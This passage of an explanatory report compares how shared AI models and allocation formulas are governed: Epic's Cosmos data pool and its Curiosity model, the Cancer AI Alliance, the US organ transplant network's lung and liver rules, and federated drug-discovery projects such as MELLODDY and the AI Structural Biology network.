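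Some of the design choices also favour certain members. The researchers left out everyone under 18 at the start of 2012, so the first models can do little for a children's hospital that contributes records. They required each patient to have had two face-to-face visits within two years, which removes people who seldom see a doctor. Cedar, where many patients have no regular doctor, might well object. The researchers also did not check whether the predictions are equally reliable for particular groups, so Dale could not tell from the results how well the model works for rural patients. The researchers had practical reasons for these choices, such as the different pattern of children's care, and they name children's data and tests on subgroups as future work.

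According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), 20 member organizations are working to validate Curiosity, and Epic plans to release it as part of its records software in March 2027. Any organization that contributes to Cosmos will be able to use it. In a Yale study of 3,000 patients who had gone home from an emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain, Curiosity was better than a conventional model at predicting who would come back and be admitted. Epic has not said publicly what standard the validation has to meet, or whether a bad result at one of the 20 organizations would delay the release.

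### Who can change the rules

A document called the Cosmos Rules of the Road governs the pool. In 2021, Tarabichi and colleagues reported that Epic made the document available to customers but did not publish it. Copies have since become public because some customers pass Epic's software on to smaller practices and post the contract terms online. ECU Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, posted its *Cosmos License Agreement* in February 2025. Acumen's *Epic Pass-Through Terms and Third Party Software and Data* (2025) includes a later copy, dated June of that year. Both copies are older than the paper on Curiosity, and Epic's contracts with large hospital systems may differ from them.

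According to Epic's *Cosmos Governance*, members elect a council of 15, up from 11 in 2021. Each organization has one vote, according to Howat and colleagues, so Dale would have as much say as Ash over who sits on the council. Under the rules, the council's two jobs are to offer strategic guidance and oversee compliance. The table shows how the rules and the surrounding contract divide the main decisions.

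| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Change the Rules of the Road | A majority of the council, and Epic |
| Give an outside company access | The council, a majority of members, and Epic |
| Suspend a user or member during a grievance | The council or Epic |
| Revise the council's procedures | Epic |
| Change the other contract terms | Epic |
| Use a member's shared tools outside Cosmos | Epic |

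A rule change needs approval from Epic and at least eight of the 15 council members. By the Banzhaf index, Epic is decisive in all 16,384 winning coalitions and each council member in 3,432 of them, which gives Epic 24 percent of the voting power and each council member about 5 percent. Those figures understate Epic's position, because Epic can block a change alone, while council members can block one only if at least eight withhold their support. New rules usually take effect 45 days after Epic posts them, but Epic can shorten that period if it considers the matter urgent.

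Another rule weakens the council's veto by allowing Epic, "as the developer of Cosmos", to revise the governance of Cosmos or the council's operating procedures. Epic presumably couldn't use this power to abolish the council's vote on rule changes, since that vote is itself in the rules. But it might be able to change how members elect the council, and then put its proposed rule change to the newly elected council.

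Acumen's copy also contains a sentence, missing from ECU Health's, that lets Epic modify the "Cosmos Terms" for all participants as far as the law allows. These are the contract terms that surround the rules, and they cover what happens when a member leaves and how much Epic has to pay if something goes wrong. The council can block a new rule about how researchers use the data, but that sentence does not require the council's consent to exit or liability terms that are worse for members.

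### Outside access and misuse

Access is hardest to get for consultants, software vendors and other outside companies. The council must recommend it, and both Epic and a majority of the members (at least 169 of 337 organizations) must agree. Apart from electing the council, this is the only decision the whole membership votes on under the rules, probably because hospitals feel strongly about strangers using their patients' records.

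Members can do research with outside funding more easily. The licence requires them to apply to Epic, which reviews the request in consultation with the council. Howat and colleagues (2026) report that Epic and the council must both approve such projects, so the council may have more influence in practice than the contract guarantees. Epic usually charges about 12 percent of the project's budget, according to Dartmouth SYNERGY's *Attestation for Epic Cosmos Slicer/Dicer* (2026), a form for researchers at one member. Under Acumen's copy of the licence, Epic shares part of the fees with the members that helped generate them.

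A member that suspects misuse reports it to Epic, and Epic and the council follow a set process to decide the grievance. The accused users must cooperate and either accept the council's decision or stop participating. While the case is open, the council or Epic can suspend a user or a whole organization. A suspended organization doesn't have to send data. Violators can permanently lose access.

Epic's older network, Care Everywhere, sends individual patients' records between hospitals. If a hospital in that network still sees a threat while a grievance is pending, it can refuse requests from the accused users. A hospital in Cosmos cannot do this, because its records are already in the pool and only the council or Epic can block anyone's access.

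### Leaving and paying for mistakes

A member can leave Cosmos at any time, but the data it has already contributed stays in use. In ECU Health's copy, the permission to use that data is "perpetual and irrevocable". The stated reason is sensible: researchers need to be able to continue and recheck their studies. But the permission also covers Epic's work on its own software, so Epic could apparently keep training new versions of Curiosity on the records of a hospital that had left in protest. The exit clauses do not mention removing a member's influence from a trained model, although some newer designs make that possible.

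A member hospital has little to bargain with, because it would lose more than Epic would if it left Cosmos. Waxler and colleagues note that only contributors can use the tools built on Cosmos, and according to Epic's *About Cosmos*, nobody can buy access. The hospital would therefore lose Curiosity, while Epic would lose one of more than 330 sources of new records. Epic has to return or destroy the data only if it shuts Cosmos down.

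Each member also agrees to indemnify the council and Epic against claims that the member, its users or its patients bring over how Cosmos is overseen. This applies even if the council or Epic was negligent. If one of Dale's patients sued the council for mishandling a report of misuse, Dale would have to pay for the council's defence and any damages, as far as the law allows. Doctors and researchers might refuse to serve on the council without protection like this. It is harder to see why Epic, which runs the system, needs the same protection at its customers' expense.

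Epic caps its liability to each member at $100,000 for all claims combined and provides Cosmos without warranty. The terms of Carequality, a framework for exchanging records between networks, are in the same set of documents from Acumen and set a limit of $3 million. It is unclear whether the $100,000 limit would apply to a harmful prediction, because Epic plans to deliver Curiosity through its records software, which hospitals license under a separate agreement, and the law on clinical AI may impose other duties.

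### What the council can do about Curiosity

The council has no documented authority over how Curiosity behaves, when Epic releases it, or what level of risk should trigger an alert. No such power appears in the Rules of the Road, on Epic's web pages about governance and Curiosity, or in the accounts by Waxler, Howat and their colleagues. Epic promises a "case-by-case evaluation" before Curiosity enters daily use but does not say who will carry it out or who can reject the result.

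Daniella Meeker of Yale, one of the Curiosity paper's 19 authors, lists the council as an affiliation, which suggests contact between the council and the project but doesn't show that the council approved anything. Tarabichi and colleagues, by contrast, state that the council approved their 2021 paper. The council might have more authority under its operating procedures, which are not attached to the public copies of the rules, or under any rules that Epic and the council have adopted since June 2025.

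The council does have some indirect influence. Epic (2023) said that it decides what data Cosmos should contain based partly on the council's guidance, and a model can't learn from data that Cosmos lacks. The rules also allow temporary restrictions on any use of the data that the council or Epic finds inconsistent with "the spirit of Cosmos". The rules on permitted uses count Epic as a user, so the council could arguably try to restrict Epic's own use of the records for training. Its case would be weak, because the same rules explicitly allow Epic to use the data to improve its software, services and analytics. A permanent ban would require a rule change, which Epic could veto.

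Members that want to build something themselves have less freedom. A member with an idea for a commercial product has to discuss it with the council and Epic. If a member's researchers develop a model inside Cosmos and want to use it elsewhere, Epic decides "in its sole discretion" whether they can, and it will refuse if the model includes Cosmos data or anything derived from it. On a strict reading, that could rule out any model trained there. Meanwhile, Epic is about to put its own model into the software its customers use every day.

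The council's authority over data also becomes less useful once a model exists. The council might have objected to training Curiosity only on adults, but controlling access to the records would not help it lower an alert threshold for rural hospitals. To lower the threshold, Dale would need a setting it could change itself or a vote on the default. Howat and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they call for validation and local adaptation before hospitals deploy tools built on Cosmos.

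A hospital's best protection may be to leave Curiosity switched off. Nearly 60 organizations, a small share of the membership, use Best Care Choices for My Patient, an earlier tool that shows doctors how similar patients responded to different treatments. This suggests that hospitals can decline such tools or at least delay adopting them. But refusing a model is a poor substitute for helping decide how it works, especially for a small hospital that could not build its own.

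### The Cancer AI Alliance keeps data at home

Four American cancer centres have chosen to share models without pooling their records. Fred Hutch, in Seattle, launched the Cancer AI Alliance with Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Johns Hopkins University. They spent about a year building a federated learning system and are now testing it in eight pilot projects.

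One of the two projects that Fred Hutch leads concerns cancer that has spread to the bones, where it can cause fractures and painful pressure on the spinal cord. Early radiation may prevent this, but up to half of patients with metastatic cancer develop bone tumours, which is too many patients to treat. The researchers want a model that identifies those at highest risk. They settle on a design using Fred Hutch's data, then send the model to the other centres. The participating centres train it by federated learning, each on about 70 percent of its own records. When the model is accurate enough, they test it on the remaining 30 percent.

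This arrangement gives the project's leader an early advantage of the kind Barbereau and colleagues observed. By the time the other three centres receive the bone model, Fred Hutch has already chosen its structure and probably what it should predict. With eight projects, the centres could take turns leading, which would spread that advantage among them. They would still have to agree on how to use a finished model, including how high a patient's risk must be to justify radiation. A centre with spare radiation equipment might choose a lower threshold than one with a waiting list.

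The alliance's decision rules are much harder to find than those of Cosmos. In its account, Fred Hutch identifies the members and explains how the data stays behind each centre's firewall, but does not mention a steering committee, a voting rule or a veto. It also does not explain how much each centre's parameters count in the merged model, who runs the central server, who owns the finished models or what happens when a centre leaves. The centres may have settled all of this in a private agreement. With only four members, they may also be able to settle much by talking.

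Technology companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA support the alliance with money and technical help. Fred Hutch does not describe any role for them in the alliance's decisions. One supporter, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, also developed the tool at the centre of Fred Hutch's other project. The tool turns plain-language research questions into computer code and runs the analysis. Fred Hutch's researchers plan to test it by analysing records from about 30,000 lung cancer patients themselves and comparing their results with the tool's. This is a useful safeguard because the people checking the tool work for an alliance member, not for the tool's developer.

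Because each centre keeps its own data, it also has a power that members of Cosmos lack. It can presumably refuse to train the model on its records for a project it objects to, whatever the others decide, and the project would lose one of its four sources of data. If the centre left the alliance, its records would be missing from every later round of training. But its earlier contributions would remain in the merged parameters unless the other three agreed to retrain the model without them.

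## The US organ transplant network: agreeing the weights in a shared score

American transplant hospitals help elect the board that sets the percentages in the formula they share, which gives them more control than Epic's customers, whose elected council has no documented say over Curiosity. The hospitals belong to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), along with the organizations that recover organs from donors, tissue-matching laboratories and professional societies. American Institutes for Research's *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System* (2026) reports about 100,000 people waiting for an organ and 40,000 transplants a year.

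The case is only an analogy for shared AI models. Nobody trains the formula on members' feedback, and anyone can check a result with a calculator. But the members all have to accept a single ranking, and their patients compete for the same lungs.

### The lung score

The network's lung formula, the composite allocation score, took effect on 9 March 2023 (Transplant Living, *New lung allocation policy in effect*, 2023). Earlier rules set hard boundaries, for example between patients inside and outside a circle (OPTN, 2020). Now each patient earns points toward five goals whenever a donor's lungs become available, and the patient with the most points gets the first offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the percentages before and after a change that took effect in May 2026.

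| Goal | What earns points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | A high risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | Long expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | A blood type, height or set of antibodies that rules out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
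| Placement efficiency | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10 | 15 |

Each percentage is the most that a goal can add to the score. A rating scale then determines how much of it a patient gets. Before the change, the scale for waiting-list survival was

points = 25 × (25^(1 − d ÷ 365) − 1) ÷ 24

where d is the number of days, out of the next 365, that the patient would be expected to live without a transplant. Someone expected to live for half the year gets 4.2 points, and someone expected to live for 73 days gets 12.6. The scale for post-transplant outcomes is a straight line, so every extra day of expected survival is worth the same. The two goals have equal percentages, but one favours extreme cases and the other does not.

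### How the network chose the percentages

In 2018 the board told its organ committees to move toward scores of this kind, but this did not oblige it to adopt any particular one (OPTN, 2021). From August to October 2020 the lung committee invited patients, clinicians and others to compare the goals in pairs. Hundreds of people took part, according to a conference abstract by Alcorn. The exercise treated children and past donors separately, so there were six attributes to compare and 15 possible pairs.

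The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns such comparisons into percentages. Suppose a doctor considers urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant, survival twice as important as a short journey, and urgency eight times as important as a short journey. The answers are slightly inconsistent, since two times two is four. A common way to reconcile them is to take the geometric mean of each goal's ratios, counting 1 for its comparison with itself:

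urgency = ∛(1 × 2 × 8) = 2.52

survival = ∛(½ × 1 × 2) = 1.00

journey = ∛(⅛ × ½ × 1) = 0.40

Dividing each by the total gives 64, 26 and 10 percent. Combining many people's answers has the same problem as averaging members' feedback in training, because a moderate average can hide two opposed camps.

The lung committee treated the results as advice. It reviewed them on 15 October 2020, and OPTN recorded that the members met again six days later to discuss the trade-offs before repeating the exercise themselves. Valapour and colleagues report that the preference exercises gave candidate biology a weight of 15 percent and patient access 20 percent. The committee wanted simulations before it set weights for the other three goals, and the final weight for patient access was 25 percent.

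The committee had good reason to be cautious. People can sincerely say that urgency matters twice as much as travel without knowing how many deaths an extra point for travel would cause. Simulations can estimate those deaths, but people have to judge how many flights are justified to prevent one. The committee therefore needed to ask people for their priorities, run simulations, and then ask whether the forecasts had changed their views.

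The network had learned a similar lesson while replacing its kidney formula, which took about a decade, as David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by the extra years of life a transplant could give them. It sounded reasonable until forecasts showed how many kidneys would move from older patients to younger ones. After years of objections, the network adopted a compromise that matches the kidneys likely to last longest with the patients likely to live longest, and mostly disregards expected survival when allocating the rest. Robinson credits public participation, openness about the formula, forecasts and later audits, but he also found that taking part demanded time and expertise that many patients did not have.

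The board approved the lung score in December 2021, after a round of public comment. In its comments that autumn, the American Society of Transplantation (AST, 2021) had asked what process the network would use to change the percentages in the future. Four years later, the network changed them by an emergency vote.

### How five percentage points reverse a ranking

Ana and Ben are invented adults waiting for the same lungs. Both have blood type O, and both would probably live for four of the five years after a transplant. Without one, Ana would live for about 122 of the next 365 days and Ben for 292. Ana's hospital is 900 nautical miles from the donor and Ben's is 100. On the distance scale in use since May 2026, Ana gets 35 percent of the available points and Ben 88 percent. The table leaves out height and antibodies, on which they score the same.

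| Goal | Ana, distance at 10% | Ben, distance at 10% | Ana, distance at 15% | Ben, distance at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 7.84 | 0.94 | 7.40 | 0.89 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | 20.00 | 20.00 | 18.89 | 18.89 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 3.50 | 8.80 | 5.25 | 13.20 |
| Total | 36.34 | 34.74 | 36.26 | 37.70 |

If distance counts for 10 percent of the score, the lungs go to Ana, who is much closer to death. At 15 percent, they go to Ben. The order flips at about 12.6 percent.

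The board also replaced the distance scale, which in this example matters more than the percentage. The old scale fell gently, giving Ana 74 percent of the distance points and Ben 88 percent. The new one is almost flat between 100 and 400 nautical miles and then drops steeply until 1,000. On the old scale, Ana would have led by 40.3 to 34.8 with distance weighted at 10 percent, and by 42.2 to 37.8 at 15 percent. Ben comes first only with both changes. Members who negotiate only over the published percentages can therefore miss much of what they are agreeing to.

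### What happened after launch

Alcorn reports that modelling before launch predicted that deaths on the waiting list would fall by more than a third. The fall so far appears to be larger. MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* reports that waiting-list mortality fell from 11.2 to 4.1 percent overall, and from 34.5 to 6.5 percent among the most urgent 5 percent of patients. The overall fall is therefore 63 percent, less than the 75 percent in the headline.

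Both figures compare the new score with the system in use before 2017, when location counted for much more. They therefore also reflect an earlier reform, which replaced local service areas with a 250-mile circle, and any general improvement in care. The score probably helped, since it was designed to move the sickest patients up the list, but this comparison can't show by how much.

The new score put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage when it launched. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to almost anyone. The old rules had favoured patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's, and the new score dropped that preference. Transplant rates for type O patients then fell significantly because the simulations had underestimated the effect, as explained by Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution and commented in a personal capacity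 on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. On 27 September 2023, less than seven months after launch, the network rescaled the blood type points so that type O patients received the full 5 points.

This correction is encouraging because the network kept records by blood type, noticed the harm and changed the formula quickly. It is also a reason to be cautious about simulations. Sinha adds that nobody has published an analysis of how the launch, the correction and the later cut from 5 points to 4.72 together affected type O patients.

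### The board and its experts disagree

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that more organs were going to patients out of turn. The organizations that recover organs are supposed to follow the ranking, but HRSA found that they departed from it more often as the lung score was introduced. The board asked the lung committee to make the ranking easier to follow, mainly by reducing travel.

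The committee had little time for modelling. It found that waiting-list deaths rose once distance counted for more than 15 percent of the score. At 15 percent, with the new scale, travel fell considerably and most of the harm to children and type O patients was avoidable, but short patients remained vulnerable. According to the summary of the board's November meeting (OPTN, 2025), the whole committee was uncomfortable with changing the score, because departures from the ranking were already falling toward their earlier level. The committee voted nine to none, with three abstentions, that the 15 percent weight with the new scale was the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. The board voted 30 to 2 to go ahead.

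The committee opposed the change but also supplied the option that the board adopted, so it is incomplete to say, as opponents often do, that the committee unanimously rejected the change. Expert advisers often face this predicament, because offering the least bad version of something they oppose makes it easier to approve.

The board's case had some merit, because a ranking can't protect anyone if members ignore it, and some directors doubted that compliance would last once scrutiny eased. The surgical and medical directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital replied in a public comment that hospitals unwilling to send teams long distances could already filter out distant offers. They thought the change would penalise older patients with scarred lungs, who may need a wide search to find a suitable donor. Penn's lung programme considered the evidence insufficient.

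The timing further weakened the board's position. It declared an emergency in November 2025, but the new percentages took effect only on 7 May 2026, and public comment opened on 20 May. Sinha argues that a six-month delay is evidence that there was no emergency. In early June a director noticed that no new comments had appeared online since 22 May, and HRSA traced the problem to a page-numbering error on the website, according to OPTN (2026). Meanwhile, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, had helped nearly 350 people send comments. Campaign letters are a poor measure of how patients in general feel, but they show that people still disputed the decision after the vote.

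One useful safeguard is that the resolution expires 12 months after taking effect unless the board adopts it permanently. If the 12 months run from 7 May, the board has until May 2027 to decide. The actions listed on OPTN's website in late November 2026 did not include a final decision.

### The fight over livers

The lung dispute was mostly between the board and a group of doctors and patients, while an earlier dispute over livers divided the network's members by region. For decades the network offered most livers first to patients in the donor's local service area and then to patients in the surrounding region. Hospitals in areas with many donors and short waiting lists could transplant patients who were less ill than those dying while they waited in New York or California.

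In July 2018 patients in New York, California and Massachusetts sued to end the local preference. Within weeks HRSA told the network that the old boundaries could not be justified under federal rules. Under those rules, where a patient lives or is listed should not determine access unless other goals, such as avoiding waste, require it. The network allowed about three and a half weeks for comment, and in December the board voted for a system that offers livers to the sickest patients within circles of up to 500 nautical miles.

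More than a dozen transplant hospitals, mostly in the South and Midwest, then sued the government and the network's contractor in federal court in Atlanta. They argued that the change would take livers from their patients, many of them poor and rural, and that the process had been rushed. The new system ran for a few days in May 2019 before the court suspended it. In January 2020 the judge declined to block it any longer, and it returned on 4 February.

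The network's monitoring later showed that livers travelled farther, very sick patients received transplants at a higher rate, and areas differed less in how ill patients had to be to get one. In 2023 The Markup, a news organization, reported that transplants had increased in New York and California and decreased in several poorer states. Supporters and opponents of the rule could therefore both cite evidence for their position. The number of donors was also growing over those years, so it is hard to say how many transplants any state gained or lost because of the rule.

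Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, explains why such a conflict can arise even when sharing produces more transplants overall. For example, two regions might each have 100 patients. North recovers 80 organs and South 40, and each wastes 10 because no suitable patient is available at the right moment, so North performs 70 transplants and South 30. If they pool their lists, waste falls from 20 organs to 8, and 112 are transplanted. If all patients are treated alike, each region gets 56 transplants, so the total rises by 12 but North loses 14.

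Okada proposes adjusting the priorities so that each region does at least as well as it would alone, or only very slightly worse. In the example, North would keep its 70 transplants and South would have 42. This should make sharing acceptable to North, and it shows that a rule can be efficient without leaving any region worse off. The adjustment resembles the floor on each member's benefit that a consortium could use in training.

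But the patients in South could fairly ask why they should accept 42. North's advantage comes from where donors happen to die, and a floor would make it permanent. The regions disagree about what each was entitled to before they began to share, and a vote can't resolve that. If South had two neighbours in the same position, the three regions could outvote North three to one. North would then lose at least 20 of its 70 transplants if the four regions shared equally, and it would still go to court. The liver case went much the same way. The board's vote produced a rule, but a federal regulation determined what kind of rule it could be, and a judge decided whether it would take effect.

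In Okada's model, a region that loses too much may refuse to take part. American hospitals can't realistically refuse, because a hospital that performs transplants must belong to the network to participate in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Members that lose out can only complain, lobby or sue. An AI consortium whose members are free to leave would probably have to offer those that lose out something closer to Okada's floor.

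### Who answers for the ranking

For nearly 40 years one nonprofit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the network's operations, and the same people governed both. The directors who judged UNOS's work were therefore also responsible for its interests. In September 2023, the Securing the U.S. Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Act allowed HRSA to divide the work among several contractors. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *HRSA Modernizes Nation’s Organ Transplant System, Ends Current Contract Monopoly* reports that the network's board became a separate corporation in August 2024. Members have since elected an entirely new board of 35.

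| Task | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set the percentages | The elected board, with advice from committees |
| Oversee the network, choose contractors and approve fees | HRSA |
| Support the board | American Institutes for Research |
| Maintain the matching software | UNOS |
| Support safety and compliance work | General Dynamics Information Technology, with Arbor Research |

The board is now independent of its contractor but depends heavily on the government. HRSA bills hospitals directly for the network's fees and approved an increase from $1,036 to $1,268 for each patient a hospital lists (OPTN, 2026). On OPTN's agenda for the board's August 2026 meeting, three of the four policy items were titled "HRSA Directive", so HRSA had chosen their subject, although the directors still vote on them.

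The government also has the power to remove members. The board has twice recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services, HRSA's parent department, permanently close an organization that recovers organs. Mukherjee (2026), in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*, reports that in August the department moved to decertify Network for Hope, which serves parts of Kentucky, Indiana, Ohio and West Virginia. Without the government, members might find it very hard to impose such a penalty on a fellow member, particularly if the closure could disrupt donation in their own area.

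Dividing the work makes it easier to replace a poor contractor, but can make mistakes harder to trace. If a patient wrongly misses an offer, the fault may lie with UNOS's software, the data a hospital entered, an organization that skipped the ranking or the formula written by the board that members elect. Replacing UNOS may also be harder than the law suggests. UNOS (2026) says that its current contract ends no later than 29 December 2026, but it describes the matching software as its own property.

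## Drug companies training together: MELLODDY and its successors

From June 2019 to May 2022, ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a shared AI model in a project called MELLODDY, which also included universities and technology firms. The model gave each company its own answers, so the companies didn't have to accept a single result, as American transplant hospitals must accept a single ranking because their patients compete for the same organs. MELLODDY is direct evidence about a shared AI model, although the model only made predictions about molecules and never had to advise anyone.

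Before a company tries a possible drug on animals or people, it runs laboratory tests called assays, which might show whether a molecule blocks a particular protein or damages liver cells. A model that predicts the results helps chemists decide which molecules to make. Each company in MELLODDY had decades of results, but it treated them as trade secrets, and competition law limits what rivals can tell each other. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the companies trained a model on all the results without showing them to one another.

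### One trunk, ten heads

The model had two parts. The trunk took a chemical fingerprint, a list recording which small structural features a molecule contains, and turned it into a shorter list of numbers. A head then turned those numbers into predictions for one company's assays:

h = σ(W₀x)

predictions for company n = Wₙh

Here x is the fingerprint, W₀ stands for the trunk's parameters, Wₙ for the parameters of company n's head, and σ is a simple mathematical function. All ten companies trained W₀ together, while Wₙ never left company n. Each round of training went as follows:

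1. Each company ran a batch of its own molecules through the trunk and its own head, then compared the predictions with its laboratory results.
2. It calculated how every parameter should change to reduce the errors, and made the changes to its head immediately.
3. It disguised the changes it wanted in the trunk and sent them to a server.
4. The server added up the disguised changes from all ten companies and sent back the total.
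5. Each company removed the remaining disguise and updated its copy of the trunk, so the ten copies stayed identical.

The trunk learned which features of a molecule tend to matter, and each head learned to predict the results of one company's assays. Companies could therefore train the trunk together without agreeing on definitions. For example, one company might call a molecule active only if it blocks a protein at a very low concentration, while another might accept a concentration ten times higher. The companies also did not have to reveal what they were measuring, because the platform identified each assay only by a column number.

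The companies therefore had no outputs to vote on. They also had little reason to exaggerate, because a company that fed the trunk false data would mostly damage its own predictions. Hospitals, by contrast, might exaggerate when a server averages their scores. The drug companies did have to agree on the inputs, and they jointly approved a manual for preparing the data. The platform allowed companies to share a head for assays they had in common, such as standard safety tests from outside laboratories.

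Ash and Dale could use the same design for a model that predicts how urgent a case is. They would train one trunk on both hospitals' patients, and each would train its own head on what its doctors would have advised. But Dale's head would learn only from Dale's cases, which might be too few.

### What each company gained

The main training data contained roughly 100 million measurements, covering about 20 million molecules and 40,000 assays. The companies added some 2 billion cruder measurements, which they used to train the model but not to evaluate it. Computing in the final year cost $1.19 million.

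All ten companies got better predictions from the shared model than from models trained on their own data. The typical gain was 4 percent for sorting active molecules from inactive ones and 2 percent for estimating how active they were. The typical shared model could also make confident predictions about a range of molecules 10 percent wider. The first two figures are shares of the distance to a perfect score:

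gain = (shared model's score − own model's score) ÷ (1 − own model's score)

The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at sorting molecules. A company that started at 0.700 would have reached 0.712. Gains were larger for assays of toxicity and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, perhaps because these assays are similar across companies. The figures are more than four years old, so they are useful mainly as a record of what persuaded rivals to cooperate.

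It is harder to tell how evenly the companies gained. Slides from the MELLODDY project report that in the second yearly run, predictions about absorption and related processes improved by an average of 1.63 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.013. If 0.013 is a fraction, the spread between companies was 1.3 percentage points, almost as large as the average gain. Andrew Buchanan, formerly a principal scientist at AstraZeneca, told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, that companies with a lot of data gained little, while "if you put a little bit of data in, you got more out." The project's main scientific paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), offers a likely reason: additional data kept improving the models, but by less and less. A company with a huge archive had already gotten most of that improvement from its own data.

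The large companies had more influence over the trunk because every measurement counted equally by default, and they had more measurements. The companies tried formulas that would have evened out this influence, but the default gave a better model. No company had to accept worse predictions as a result, since for each assay it could use either the shared model or its own, whichever did better. This made joining much less risky than joining a network with one binding ranking.

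### How one company could stop a run

Owkin, a French AI company, managed the server that combined the updates. Kubermatic, a German software firm, managed a second central account, which handled software versions and security keys. Each drug company kept its data in an account that only its own staff could enter. An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the platform. Every company's security experts then reviewed the findings and the code, and all ten companies signed off. After that, at least three of the companies had to review any change to the code before it went live. Requiring all ten to review every change would have been safer but very slow.

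The encryption gave each company another way to block a run. Each pair of companies agreed on a random number, which one of them added to its update and the other subtracted. For example, companies A, B and C might want to change a parameter by 4, 1 and −2, a total of 3. If the numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C, the server receives:

A: 4 + 50 + 20 = 74

B: 1 − 50 + 30 = −19

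C: −2 − 20 − 30 = −52

The server can learn nothing from any one of the three numbers, but they still add up to 3. (The companies also added a number that all of them knew and Owkin did not, so that the server could not read the total either.) If C disconnects, the server gets 74 − 19 = 55 instead of 5, the correct total for A and B, and the round is useless. Other versions of this method include a backup that can repair the total. MELLODDY left it out because secrecy already required all ten companies to stay connected.

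A company that left MELLODDY during training would have lost some secrecy, even if it had a legal right to leave. The other nine could have compared the update totals from before and after its exit and worked out which molecules it had been testing. This risk is serious because someone who sees a single company's update can tell with more than 90 percent accuracy whether a given molecule was in its data. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets members join or leave only in groups.

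Each company finished with a copy of the trunk and its own head, so it could use the model without asking anyone's permission. Oldenhof and colleagues do not say who legally owned the trunk or who could have licensed it to outsiders.

### Protein structures: the AI Structural Biology consortium

A newer group of drug companies has trained a single model with no private heads. The AI Structural Biology consortium, which now calls itself a network, works with OpenFold3, an open-source model from Columbia University that predicts the shape of a protein and how a small molecule fits into it. Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (October 2025) reported that Bristol Myers, Takeda and Astex were joining AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson to train OpenFold3 further. The network has since grown to nine members, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, a web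 page from Apheris, the Berlin company that operates the network.

These companies did not need separate heads because they all wanted the same answer, and an experiment can show whether a predicted structure is right. They argued instead about data, and had to settle on a common format, quality thresholds, which structures to include, and how to set some aside for testing without revealing what each company had.

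The first project trained OpenFold3 on 20,167 private structures. The main public archive has more than 240,000, but only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug. Apheris reports that on 1,056 structures held back for testing, the share of molecules the model placed correctly rose from 28.9 to 46.8 percent, and the share of high-quality predictions of the surface where molecule and protein meet rose from 35.6 to 52.1 percent. The new model beat the best public model by 10 or 11 percentage points on these measures and beat every version trained on one company's data alone. These rises look much larger than MELLODDY's, but they are measured from a public model, whereas MELLODDY's were measured from models the companies had already trained on their own archives. The averages do not show whether all five companies gained equally.

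Apheris combines the updates, plans the projects and arranges the contracts. Each company inspects Apheris' software, installs it behind its own security and decides which computations may use its data. As in MELLODDY, one absent company can hold up everyone. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that no round can finish until every company has sent its update, a rule Apheris chose mainly so that all five companies would contribute equally. If one company takes 24 seconds longer than the rest in each round, 500 rounds take more than three extra hours, while the others' reserved computers sit idle. Apheris therefore made any company whose computers or security approvals weren't ready wait for the next training cycle.

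The participating companies own the finished model's parameters. There were no plans to make the model available to anyone else, according to an extract from a 2025 *Nature* article reposted by Human Progress. Amsen writes that the training will improve the public tool for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with that report. The original OpenFold3 remains open, but the version trained on private structures does not appear to be.

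Members choose which projects to join, and only those that join a project receive its model. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are now training a model to predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins, in a project called AISB Bind. A company that dislikes a plan can stay out of it, so it needs a veto less. This works because drug companies can do without a particular model more easily than Dale's patients could do without emergency advice.

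Apheris describes its role as "neutral by design", and it does not compete with its members to develop drugs. But it has a commercial interest, because it sells Apheris Foundry, a product that uses capabilities from its networks. The members' contracts should specify what Apheris may reuse.

Eli Lilly's TuneLab puts a single company in charge. Lilly lets others use some of its models, and in return they let Lilly train those models on their data. By April 2026 more than 600 companies had applied and Lilly had accepted about 50, after interviews about their science. This may be a good deal for a small biotech firm, but the firm has no obvious say in how Lilly develops the models.

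### What people who run these projects report

Most published accounts of such projects come from the people promoting them. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) probed more deeply in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. Between May and September 2025 they interviewed 21 people who had worked on federated learning between organizations, mainly in health and finance. Ten came from platforms that supply the software and coordination, seven were researchers, and four worked for organizations that own data and would use the model. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and used open questions that varied with the person's role.

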